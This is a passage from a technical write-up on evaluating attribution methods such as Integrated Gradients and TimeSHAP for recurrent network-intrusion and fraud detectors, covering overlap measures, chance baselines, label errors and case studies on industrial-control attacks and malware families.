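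| Time steps with the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: similarity | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

When the signal came early, the ordinary LSTM did little better than guessing. It had not learned to use the signal, so the low gradients there were accurate. When the signal came in the middle, the LSTM was almost always right. It must have used the signal, because nothing else distinguished the classes, yet the similarity was again 0.000.

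Fading gradients may not fully explain low similarity scores, because the similarity measure depends on the size of the gradients as well as their location. A very confident network with small gradients everywhere would also score near 0. An LSTM with max pooling, which passes the largest value of each state entry over time to the final layer, reached 99.9% accuracy on the early signal but a similarity of 0.002. Pooling gives early steps a short path to the output, so distance alone probably did not cause that low score.

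In a more convincing experiment, Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which task a person was performing, using brain scans of the task followed by scans of a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet when the LSTM's inputs were ranked by gradient, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, but removing the inputs that the attention network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The LSTM evidently relied on earlier scans that its gradients ranked too low.

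All of these experiments used plain gradients, which Ismail and colleagues chose as representative of more complex gradient methods. Integrated Gradients should handle saturated gates better if it uses enough steps, so the results show a risk for the check but not its size.

Late events do not always dominate, either. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer LSTM to detect attacks in network connections, with an output after every packet. For most attack types, the LSTM's confidence rose over the first few packets and then stayed close to 1. Varying a feature of a single packet changed the prediction mainly when that packet was among the first few. This is plausible because the port numbers and protocol are the same in every packet of a connection, so the first packet already contains them. However, Hartl and colleagues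 measured each packet's effect on the output at that same packet, so they did not establish how much the early packets contributed to the final score.

### How context events share the credit

A context event can change how the network processes a later malicious event. For example, an administrator's log-on from WS-17 is more suspicious if M. Lopez logged on there first, because that suggests the machine is an ordinary employee's workstation. A detector that uses the earlier log-on in this way is not using a shortcut.

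Let $x_1$ stand for Lopez's log-on and $x_7$ for the administrator's. Suppose the first log-on opens a gate $g$, which switches from 0 to 1 when $x_1$ passes a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$F = g(x_1)\,x_7$$

The output is 1 if both events are present and 0 otherwise. On the line from a zero reference, $x_1$ and $x_7$ both equal $\alpha$. The gradient for $x_7$ is $g(\alpha)$, which is 0 until $\alpha$ reaches $\theta$ and 1 from there on, so the malicious log-on gets an attribution of $1 - \theta$. By completeness, the context event gets the remaining $\theta$.

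The malicious event therefore gets 45% of the attribution with a threshold of 0.55, but only 10% with a threshold of 0.9. This change in threshold doesn't affect the network's output on any real session, because each log-on is either present or absent. A low share for a malicious event may mean only that the network needs the event's context and that the gate happens to open late on the line from the baseline to the input.

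### Benchmarks and newer variants for time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) followed the work on fading gradients with a much broader comparison in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 synthetic datasets with known signal locations and tested ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a convolutional network and a Transformer. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy, so poor attributions could not simply reflect a failure to learn the task.

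In their main test, they replaced the most highly attributed inputs with new draws from the process that generated the data. If the attributions were good, accuracy should have fallen faster than when they replaced inputs at random. For the LSTM, none of the methods clearly differed from random assignment.

Across architectures, the methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features within them. If one feature in a time step had a high attribution, nearly all the others did too. This is a bigger problem for the scores of an event's fields than for the event's total attribution. An analyst might correctly find that event 5 mattered but be unable to tell whether the action or the account was responsible. The poor LSTM result also concerns individual features at individual times, so event totals might do better.

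Ismail and colleagues proposed Temporal Saliency Rescaling as a remedy. It masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole set of attributions changes. If the change is large, it repeats the procedure with individual features, then multiplies the time step's score by the feature's score. Applied to plain gradients on the convolutional network, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the signal stayed in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied. The method takes a lot of computation because it recomputes the attributions for every masked step.

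*TIMING* (2025) proposes a "temporality-aware" version of Integrated Gradients to address the ordinary method's limitations on time series. It notes that the usual reference for time series is zero, so all the time steps shrink by the same proportion along the line from the input to the reference. Ordinary Integrated Gradients therefore never evaluates a session with the password copying at full strength and the administrator's log-on absent, even though such a session would help separate their effects.

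*Guided by Stars* (2025) applies Integrated Gradients to concepts instead of raw inputs. The concepts come from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. In a detector, a concept could be "an administrator's log-on follows password copying". The gradient is then taken only between the concept and the output, which avoids the long chain of state updates. But this gives one score per concept, so the analyst would still have to work out which events made the concept true before comparing the scores with event labels.

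*Jacobian Scopes* found a bias towards early words in large language models, but LSTMs are biased towards late ones, so an analyst can't apply one standard correction for position to every detector.

### TimeSHAP: replacing events instead of using gradients

Another option is to avoid gradients. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) replaces whole events with an average event and uses the resulting changes in the score to estimate each event's Shapley value. This is the average change in the score when the event is added to a set of other events, taken over all the orders in which the events could be added. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness.

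In the gate example, both log-ons get a Shapley value of 0.5 whatever the threshold, because the calculation only uses sequences in which each event is either present or replaced. For the same reason, the calculation cannot miss a saturated gate's change in value, as Integrated Gradients can with too few points.

The drawback is the number of combinations. A sequence of $n$ events has $2^n$ of them, and half of the sequences that Bento and colleagues examined had more than 138 events. TimeSHAP therefore samples up to 32,000 combinations and treats the oldest events as a single group. To decide where the group ends, it works backwards from the latest event. At each position it splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part and calculates the old part's Shapley value from four scores:

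$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\big[f(\text{old}) - f(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{recent})\big]$$

Here $f(\text{old})$ is the score with only the old events present, and the other terms are defined the same way. Once $|\phi_{\text{old}}|$ falls below a tolerance, all the old events become one group. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median number of units to explain fell from 138.5 to 14. The standard deviation of the values over repeated runs, relative to their mean, fell from 1.71 to 0.98.

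This grouping can hide the effect of an old malicious event. If an old harmless event lowers the score by about as much as the malicious event raises it, the group's total will be close to zero and neither event will get a separate value. An analyst checking for reliance on malicious events should therefore keep the labelled events out of the group, at least when they are old.

Bento and colleagues tried TimeSHAP on a GRU that detects bank account takeovers. The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% were log-ins, 20% transactions and 10% "enrollments", such as a password change or a log-in from a new device. The model caught 84.3% of the fraud in the validation data at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 79.9% in the test data at a rate of 0.89%.

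In flagged sequences, the latest event accounted for an average of 41% of the score, and earlier events for the other 59%. Events more than about five steps back contributed almost nothing on average, but in a significant number of sequences, events up to 20 steps back contributed a lot. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while an enrollment four steps earlier contributed 0.48. The enrollment was directly followed by a log-in and a transaction, a familiar pattern in stolen accounts.

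These explanations are plausible because they agree with fraud analysts' expectations, but the study had no event labels to compare them with. The high attribution TimeSHAP gave to the client's age has better support, because a later audit found more false positives among older clients. The audit does not confirm how TimeSHAP divided the score among events.

### Finding the manipulated sensor in industrial attacks

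Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, did have labels for what the attackers had changed. They studied industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks. An attacker can falsify a sensor reading or a command to an actuator, such as a valve or pump. They asked whether attribution methods could identify the falsified component after a detector raised an alarm.

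The study used 156 manipulations, 67 from attacks on two real water-treatment and distribution testbeds and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. The five detectors were two statistical models and three neural networks: a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM. Each neural network predicted the plant's next state from the previous 50 time steps and raised an alarm if the prediction error was too large. The attributions therefore explained a prediction error rather than an attack classifier's score.

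Fung and colleagues compared eight attribution methods with simply ranking the components by their raw prediction errors. Their measure, AvgRank, is the position of the manipulated component in the ranking divided by the number of components, averaged over all manipulations. A value of 0.1 means the manipulated component was on average a tenth of the way down the list. Random rankings would give about 0.5.

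Three methods remained after a preliminary test. The saliency map multiplies each input by its gradient, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LEMNA fits a simpler model to the detector's outputs on altered inputs. The table gives each method's AvgRank at two moments, and lower values are better.

| Method | At the alarm: convolutional | At the alarm: GRU | At the alarm: LSTM | From the attack's start: convolutional | From the attack's start: GRU | From the attack's start: LSTM |
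|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.146 | 0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.221 | 0.248 | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.107 |

At the moment of the alarm, the attribution methods did worse than the raw errors for every network. Even the raw errors ranked the manipulated component first in only 24% to 39% of the detected cases. An earlier study had reported success in eight of ten attacks on one of the testbeds, but that testbed's dataset contained 32 attacks.

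The timing of the alarm explains much of the difference. If the alarm came early, most of the 50 time steps were still normal, and if it came late, other parts of the plant had already reacted to the manipulation and looked abnormal too. Of the convolutional network's 103 detections, 52 came within the first 50 time steps of the attack and 41 after the first 100. When Fung and colleagues instead used the 50 time steps that began with the attack, which requires knowing in hindsight when it began, all three attribution methods improved for every network, and LEMNA did best. LEMNA worked about as well on attacks that the convolutional network had missed (0.106) as on those it had detected (0.112).

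An attribution can be correct even when it ranks the attacked sensor low. When a falsified reading makes a tank overflow, other sensors also contribute to the prediction error, and a faithful attribution should reflect that. The labels identify where the attacker intervened, which may differ from what the detector responded to.

An event's share of the attribution also depends on when the analyst computes the explanation. Suppose the linear network from the start of this section processes the Lopez session and every event has the value 1. Directly after event 7, the two malicious events receive about 42% of the attribution. After event 10, they receive about 19%, because three harmless events with higher weights have followed. The network is the same at both points, so an analyst should decide in advance when to compute the explanation, such as at the first alarm or the end of the session,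 and do the same for every sequence.

The type of component also made a large difference. With the convolutional network, LEMNA had an AvgRank of 0.034 for actuators with continuous values and 0.085 for sensors, but 0.291 for actuators with categories such as on and off. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat categories as continuous. Event data consist largely of categories, although embeddings represent them differently from the raw numbers used in this study. LEMNA's AvgRank also rose from 0.070 to 0.252 when attackers manipulated several components at once.

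Gradual attacks were even harder. In a small test on five sensors, replacing a sudden change with a slow drift increased the average time before the convolutional network's alarm from 200 to 1,232 seconds. LEMNA's AvgRank at the alarm rose from 0.117 to 0.551, about what a random ranking would give.

No method was best in every case, so Fung and colleagues combined the raw errors, the saliency map and LEMNA, giving the two attribution methods extra weight for actuators. The combination did better than any of the three alone. They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful imperfect rankings would be. A list of 20 components that omitted the manipulated one 10% of the time scored 3.14 out of 5, or moderately useful.

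Integrated Gradients did not pass a preliminary test in which Fung and colleagues changed one input by two standard deviations and kept the prediction error at zero otherwise. The simpler saliency map did better on all nine combinations of network and dataset. For Integrated Gradients, they used 200 steps and took the average normal value of each component as the reference. They suspect that no single reference represents a plant's normal behaviour well.

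## Measuring how far attribution falls on malicious events

Fung and colleagues' AvgRank suits an attack on a single component, because it needs only that component's rank. An attack session usually contains several malicious events, and there are several ways to measure how much attribution falls on them. These measures can give conflicting results for the same session, and none means much unless it is compared with a suitable chance level.

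An invented session has 200 events, 10 of them malicious. If we sort the events from highest to lowest attribution, the malicious ones rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 15, 40 and 120. Together they account for 60% of the attribution. For now, we assume that no event has a negative attribution.

### The measures

Let $N$ be the number of events, $M$ the set of malicious events and $m$ the number of events in $M$. Event $t$ has attribution $A_t$, and $h_k$ is the number of malicious events among the $k$ events with the highest attributions. If we pair every malicious event with every context event, $u$ is the number of pairs in which the context event has the higher attribution. Here $u$ is 152, out of 1,900 pairs.

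| Measure | Formula | Random attributions | Invented session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 if the top event is malicious, otherwise 0 | 5% | 1 |
| Precision among the top 10 | $h_{10}/10$ | 5% | 70% |
| Recall among the top 10 | $h_{10}/m$ | 5% | 70% |
| Share of attribution | $\sum_{t \in M} A_t \big/ \sum_t A_t$ | 5% | 60% |
| Ranking AUC | $1 - u/\big(m(N-m)\big)$ | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The pointing game comes from image recognition, and Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) adapted it to text in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. An input counts as a hit if the event with the highest attribution is malicious, and accuracy is the proportion of inputs that are hits. The measure suits an analyst who has time to look at only one event per alarm, but it ignores every event ranked below the first. A malicious event with 6% of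 the attribution is a hit if it ranks first, even if context events hold the other 94%.

Precision and recall depend on $k$. The top 20 events include eight malicious ones, so raising $k$ from 10 to 20 lowers precision to 40% and raises recall to 80%. When $k$ equals the number of malicious events, precision and recall are equal. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls this value relevance rank accuracy. This measure can mislead when a classifier needs only part of an attack. If the password copying alone decides the score, the other nine malicious events may have attributions close to zero, in nearly arbitrary order. Precision among the top 10 could then be as low as 10%, even though the classifier relies entirely on the attack.

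The share of attribution that falls on malicious events, which Arras and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy, would be high in that case. But a single event can account for most of it, so a high share doesn't mean the classifier uses most of the attack. Ismail and colleagues combined share and precision. They took the inputs with high attributions and calculated what share of those inputs' attribution fell on the informative ones.

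The ranking AUC is the chance that a random malicious event has a higher attribution than a random context event. When malicious events are rare, it can be high even if many context events rank above them. If the ten malicious events had ranks 11 to 20, the AUC would rise from 0.92 to 0.95, although none of them would be in the top 10. The area under the precision-recall curve, calculated as the average of the precision at each malicious event's rank, would fall from 0.73 to 0.33.

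Random attributions give this area a value of about $m/N$, so it's hard to compare between sessions with different proportions of malicious events. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, therefore rescale it:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - m/N}{1 - m/N}$$

Random attributions now score about 0 and perfect ones 1. The invented session scores 0.72.

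No single measure is enough, but the share of attribution and precision among the top $m$ events together cover most needs. They account for both the size of the attributions and how many of the $m$ highest-ranked events are malicious.

### Chance levels for position, type and rarity

In the invented session, attribution falls on malicious events far more than chance, the simplest baseline, would predict. Ten events chosen at random would include 0.5 malicious ones on average, and the probability of including seven or more is about 6 in a billion. The malicious events' 60% share of attribution is twelve times what they would get if attribution were spread evenly.

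Now suppose that all ten malicious events are among the last 20 events of the session, and that the network gives more weight to late events, as recurrent networks often do. If the ten highest attributions all fall within those 20 events, a random choice of ten of them would include five malicious events on average, and seven or more about 9% of the time. A 60% share of attribution is no longer impressive either, because attribution spread evenly over the last 20 events would put 50% on the malicious ones.

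Poerner and colleagues had the same problem with real networks. Their networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. A random word was the subject 27% of the time, while the last word before the verb was the subject about 66% of the time. Integrated Gradients identified the subject 78% of the time for an LSTM. That is nearly three times the random rate, but only 12 points better than always choosing the last word, which doesn't use the network.

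The chance level should therefore compare malicious events with similar context events. One way is to divide the session into groups, such as late log-ons and late file operations. If group $g$ has $n_g$ events, of which $m_g$ are malicious, and $k_g$ of the top $k$ events fall into it, the expected number of malicious events in the top $k$ is

$$E = \sum_g k_g\,\frac{m_g}{n_g}$$

Suppose the last 20 events are 12 remote log-ons, nine of them malicious, and eight other events, one of them malicious. If the top ten contains nine log-ons and one other event, the expected number of malicious events in it is 9 × 9/12 + 1 × 1/8, or about 6.9. The observed seven is therefore about what we'd expect from a network that relies on late log-ons whether or not they are malicious. The analyst can check the share of attribution in a similar way, by shuffling the attributions within each group many times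 and recalculating the share each time.

The analyst should also compare rare malicious events with equally rare context events, because training may leave rare events with short embeddings, which can affect their attributions whether or not they are malicious. If no equally rare context events exist, for instance because only the attackers used a certain tool, the analyst has to leave those malicious events out of the matched comparison and state how many there were.

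Matching by type is also a stricter test. A detector that reacts to any copying of stored passwords may be working as intended, but that reaction doesn't raise its score when malicious copying is compared with harmless copying. I would report the overlap with and without this matching.

Research on eye movements offers another correction. People tend to look at the centre of a picture, so a model that always predicts the centre scores well. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes the shuffled AUC, which takes its negative examples from places where people looked in other pictures. The equivalent for event data would use context events at positions where other sessions have malicious ones. The shuffled AUC can overcorrect, though, and may favour models biased towards the edges, according to *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020). Comparing events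 from the same part of the same session avoids most of this problem.

### Tests on data with known relevant inputs

Researchers have mostly used these measures to judge attribution methods on tasks where they knew which inputs mattered. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues built hybrid documents by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining ten at a time. They classified each hybrid and counted a hit if the word with the highest attribution came from a document whose label matched the prediction. They discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences' source documents, which removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids.

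The table shows pointing-game accuracy for business reviews, either positive or negative, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. Integrated Gradients attributed the logit, using 50 steps and a zero baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network, and LIMSSE fits a linear model to the network's outputs on short pieces of the text.

| Method | Reviews: GRU | Reviews: LSTM | Newsgroups: GRU | Newsgroups: LSTM |
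|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

For the GRU, Integrated Gradients is slightly more accurate on reviews than on newsgroups, but chance accuracy is much higher on reviews. The rescaling that Baer and colleagues use gives 0.48 for reviews and 0.76 for newsgroups. The weak result for the LSTM on newsgroups surprised Poerner and colleagues, who had expected integration to help with saturation. They suggest that integration may need more steps.

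An attribution method can score a hit in this test even when the network relies on a cue that isn't sensible. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network can learn it as a sign of that topic. One method highlighted the name in an electronics post, where a human annotator had not marked it as relevant. With human labels, this counts as a mistake even if the network did use the name, but it would count as a hit with labels based on the fragment's origin.

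*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reused the design with texts that mix human and machine writing. One could also splice harmless and attack sessions together, but a sequence that breaks off in the middle of a log-on may disrupt a recurrent detector's predictions.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, used a simpler task in which it is clearer which inputs matter. Each sequence contained two marked numbers among irrelevant ones, and an LSTM with a single hidden unit had to add them or subtract the second from the first. They trained 50 networks for each task and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. For every method, they measured the share of absolute attribution that fell on the two relevant steps. By chance, this share would be about 15%.

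On addition, gradient times input (multiplying the gradient by the input) scored 99.7% and occlusion (replacing each input with zeros) scored 99.8%. On subtraction, gradient times input scored 98.3%, but occlusion fell to 25.4%. Arras and colleagues think occlusion did worse because the networks had always seen two marked numbers in training and responded unpredictably when one was missing. Two variants of LRP scored about 15% on subtraction, no better than chance, while another scored 99.3%. They left out Integrated Gradients because earlier comparisons had found it inferior. Gradient times input is Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and a single step, but its success on such a simple task is only weak support for using Integrated Gradients on a large detector.

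The later benchmark by Arras and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI, did include Integrated Gradients. A network was given computer-generated pictures of three to ten objects and answered questions such as what the small cyan sphere was made of. For 39,761 simple questions, only one object was relevant. The network answered 98.2% of these correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored the explanations of the correct answers. On average, Integrated Gradients put 71% of the attribution on the relevant object, compared with 85% for LRP. With an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients put only 27% there.

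The 71% figure is favourable because Arras and colleagues chose the best reference and the best way of combining colour channels for each method on the same benchmark used to measure the overlap. They also used between 300 and 30,000 steps, depending on the image. An analyst checking a detector cannot tune the method this way, because choosing the settings with the highest overlap would bias the result towards the answer the analyst hopes for.

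In 2025, Baer and colleagues placed patterns such as pulses, waves and level shifts at random positions in time series of noise, then trained two convolutional networks to tell two versions of each pattern apart. When the classes differed in the length of a level shift, both networks classified every test series correctly. Yet Integrated Gradients' rescaled score for the longer shift was −0.10 in both networks, which is worse than chance.

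The probable reason is that the attributions concentrate on the edges of the shift, while the labels cover all of it. This could also happen with an attack made up of a long run of similar events, if a detector needs only the beginning and end of the run. Scores also differed between classes. For one network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.25 on short pulses and 0.71 on long ones.

Baer (2026) turned this approach into a software package, *xaitimesynth*, which generates labelled time series and calculates most of the measures above, including the pointing game, the share of attribution and the ranking AUC. Baer warns that the data generator can introduce unintended differences between classes, which a network may use instead of the planted pattern. We can therefore be sure which inputs are relevant only if the data contain no such shortcut.

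Recent work on language models tests whether explanations show which of two documents a model took its answer from. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) compares how highly the words of one document rank when the model used it and when it used the other. Because the document keeps its place in both cases, a simple tendency to rank early or late words higher cancels out. Using this kind of comparison, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that the difference for Integrated Gradients was mostly close to zero, so it often failed to show which document the model had used. This result is discouraging for using Integrated Gradients to check reliance on malicious events, although the models tested were not recurrent attack detectors.

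### Control models and a second method

Matching events on position, type and rarity only corrects for influences that the analyst has thought of. Control models can reveal others. One such control is an untrained network with the detector's architecture and random weights, given the same events. If 45% of its attribution falls on the malicious events, compared with 60% for the trained detector, the architecture and the encoding of the events account for much of the detector's share. The untrained network's output may hardly differ between the session and the reference, which makes shares of the total attribution unstable, so it is safer to compare how the events rank.

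An untrained network also lacks learned embeddings. To include the effects of training, the analyst can shuffle the sequence labels in the training data and train the same architecture again. This network learns something from the events, perhaps by memorising individual sessions, but its labels are unrelated to attacks. The analyst needs several networks of each kind, because any one may be unusual. The detector's overlap should clearly exceed that of both kinds. A detector that relies on a shortcut close to the attack could still pass, since shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the shortcut.

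If a second attribution method gives a similar overlap, the result is less likely to be a peculiarity of Integrated Gradients. The best choice is a method that works differently, such as occlusion. But occlusion can also be wrong, and it was the method that failed on the subtraction task. So if the two disagree, the analyst knows only that at least one of them is misleading.

### Negative attributions

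Attributions can be negative when an event lowers the score. Suppose the malicious events have a total of 0.80, some context events add 0.60 and others subtract 0.50. The sum is 0.90, and there are three ways to calculate the malicious share:

- With signs, it is 0.80/0.90, or 89%.
- With positive attributions only, it is 0.80/1.40, or 57%.
- With absolute values, it is 0.80/1.90, or 42%.

The signed share is the least suitable because large positive and negative contributions from context events can cancel out. It can also exceed 100%. The check is about what raised the attack score, so it makes sense to use the positive attributions and report the negative ones separately. Malicious events with negative attributions deserve a closer look because they apparently made the session seem more harmless.

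Discarding the signs before ranking can make the ranking much less accurate. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of Integrated Gradients that scored each word only by the length of its averaged gradient vector. For the LSTM on newsgroups, its accuracy was 0.26, compared with 0.60 for the signed version and 0.22 for random. They explained the drop by saying that this version cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also left out the multiplication by the word's embedding, which may account for part of the drop.

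Cancellation also affects tests that mask many inputs at once. *TIMING* argues that such tests understate how well signed methods like Integrated Gradients work, because the effects of positive and negative inputs offset each other.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A harmless session that sets off an alarm has no malicious events, so its overlap is undefined and the average excludes it. False alarms are still a good place to look for shortcuts. If the virus scan has the highest attribution in most of them, it may well be contributing to the correct alarms too. The analyst should list the event types with the highest attributions in false alarms and compare them with those in detected attacks.

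Missed attacks do contain malicious events, but the detector often scores these sessions close to the reference. The total attribution is then near zero, and dividing by it gives erratic shares, so it's more useful to look at the attributions themselves. If the malicious events have clearly positive attributions, they raised the score, but the rest of the session lowered it enough for the detector to miss the attack. If their attributions are near zero, the detector may not have responded to them at all.

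Chance levels can also differ between correct and incorrect predictions. In the verb experiment, Poerner and colleagues checked whether the top word was a noun with the number that the network had predicted. For the GRU, the top word according to Integrated Gradients passed this test in 94% of correct predictions and 54% of incorrect ones. Random words passed in 33% and 12%, so the attributions did better on the incorrect predictions when measured as a multiple of the chance rate.

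### Errors in the event labels

Missing and false labels have different effects. If two of the ten malicious events in the invented session had no label, and each had the average attribution for a malicious event, the measured share would fall from 60% to 48%. Chance would fall from 5% to 4%, so the share would still be twelve times chance. If someone labelled ten context events as malicious by mistake, the share would rise only to about 62%, but chance would double to 10%. Because malicious events are rare, mislabelling about 5% of context events is enough to halve the ratio of share to chance.

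Systematic labelling errors are worse. A red-team log may list the attackers' log-ons but not the programs they started afterwards, so a detector that relies on those programs gets a low overlap. If the labels cover everything that happened during an attack, a virus scan that ran at the same time counts as malicious, and a detector that uses the scan as a shortcut gets a higher overlap. If analysts used the detector's own attributions to decide which events were malicious, the comparison is circular.

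When it isn't clear where an attack begins and ends, measuring attribution against both a strict and a broad set of labels can show how much the result depends on where the line is drawn. Arras and colleagues did this for 100,000 complex questions in CLEVR-XAI, which had no single correct set of relevant objects. For event data, a strict set might include only the actions that carried out the attack, while a broad set might also include its preparation and consequences.

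### Uncertainty over sessions and campaigns

The 10,000 events in fifty attack sessions of 200 events each are not independent pieces of evidence. The attributions in a session add up to a fixed total, so a larger share for one event leaves less for the others. Sessions can also be related if they come from the same campaign, with the same attackers using the same tools.

Suppose the fifty sessions come from five campaigns of ten sessions each, and the top event is malicious in 70% of them. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 83%. With $b$ sessions per campaign and a correlation of $\rho$ between sessions in the same campaign, the effective number of sessions is

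$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation is 0.5, the effective sample size is only about nine sessions, and the interval widens to roughly 40% to 100%. With more campaigns, the analyst could resample whole campaigns and recalculate the average overlap each time. Five campaigns are too few for this to be reliable, so it is better to report each campaign's result separately.

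A detector's average overlap can also hide differences between types of attack, such as a high overlap on password theft and a low one on data theft. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) makes this point about scores averaged across classes, and the difference between short and long pulses shows that it applies to overlap as well.

Retraining adds more variation. In the subtraction task, the 25.4% for occlusion was an average over 50 networks with a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points, although all 50 solved the task almost perfectly. An overlap calculated for one trained detector may therefore not hold for a retrained version, even if the architecture, training data and accuracy stay the same.

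## What security studies found when they compared attributions with known behaviour

A complete check needs a recurrent detector, attributions from Integrated Gradients and a label for every event, but no study in this section had all three. Fung and colleagues knew which components of the industrial control systems had been manipulated by attackers, but Integrated Gradients failed their preliminary test. Other researchers compared attributions with descriptions of what a type of malware does, with the features that analysts look at, or with parts of the input that should be irrelevant. Some of these comparisons exposed real faults in detectors and training data, but most had no chance baseline, so a good match is hard to interpret.

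### Known behaviour of malware families

The comparison most like the Lopez example comes from Prasse and colleagues. They used web traffic from 348 companies, training on one day in June 2020 and testing on one day in July. A Cisco intrusion detection system converted the traffic into events. Hand-written rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors produced some of these events, while others only recorded context, such as a software update. Each input covered 21 five-minute intervals of one user's activity, or about 57 events on average.

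Prasse and colleagues trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer to name the malware behind the traffic. They calculated attributions only for the transformer, which relates all the intervals to one another directly instead of carrying a state from one to the next, because it was the most accurate overall. We can't tell whether the LSTM's attributions would have matched known behaviour equally well. The LSTM was marginally better at naming malware families (99.5% correct against 99.2%), but always answering "ArcadeYum" would have been right 98.8% of the time, because 6,231 of the 6,305 test examples belonged to that family, so neither figure is impressive.

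Prasse and colleagues' main example is njRAT, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It sends stolen information in the part of a web request that normally identifies the browser, and it reaches its operators through dynamic DNS, a service that lets a fixed name point to a changing address. In one test sequence, the most important events included "unexpected application", "information stealer", "suspicious domain from dynamic DNS" and "anomalous destination". They concluded that this explanation matched njRAT's known behaviour.

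They then averaged the attributions over all the examples that the transformer had assigned to each family.

| Family | Test examples | Known behaviour | Three events with the highest average attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcadeYum | 6,231 | Downloads advertisements in the background | Non-user activity; advertisement site; downloading graphical image |
| njRAT | 37 | Sends out stolen data; uses dynamic DNS | Unexpected application; information stealer; suspicious domain from dynamic DNS |
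| Malicious Android firmware | 30 | Sends out user data; uses dynamic DNS | Suspicious domain from dynamic DNS; information stealer; favicon |
| WannaCry | 7 | Older versions contact computer-generated domain names | Data upload via HTTPS; data upload; contact with generated domains |

The attributions seem to match known behaviour well for the first three families. For WannaCry, Prasse and colleagues explain the contact with generated domains and several lower-ranked events, but not the two uploads ranked highest. With so few WannaCry examples, a single unusual one could also have changed the ranking.

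They judged all of these matches by reading the lists, without event labels or an estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. Matches are easy to find this way because some events suit almost any malware. "Non-user activity" and "inconsistent user time activity" are among the top ten events for all four families, so finding them on WannaCry's list is little evidence that the transformer had learned anything about WannaCry. A simple remedy would be to remove the family names from the four lists and ask analysts to match each name to its list. A random guess would get all four right one time in 24.

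The labels also depended on the events. Analysts decided which malware was present by inspecting the same network events that the transformer received, together with outside information about the servers and sometimes the program files. The "information stealer" event is a detector's classification, and the analysts placed both njRAT and the Android firmware in the category "information stealer". If that event influenced their decision, the transformer would learn to rely on it and the attributions would highlight it, even if the detector had been wrong.

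The reference input replaced the events with zero embeddings but kept the original time gaps and byte counts, so Integrated Gradients gave the time gaps and byte counts an attribution of exactly zero, whether or not the transformer used them. If the transformer recognised ArcadeYum partly by the volume of advertising it downloaded, this analysis could not have shown this.

The task also differed from attack detection, because the networks had to tell types of malware apart and the data excluded most harmless traffic. An event that accompanies every type of malware could be essential for detecting an infection but useless for identifying the type, so it might get little attribution here and a lot in an attack detector.

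Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, report a similar match for DAMD, a convolutional network that reads an Android app's instructions in order. Within each of the three malware families they examined, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) picked out the same sequence of instructions in every sample. In the GoldDream family, this sequence belonged to the code that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores the information before sending it to an outside server.

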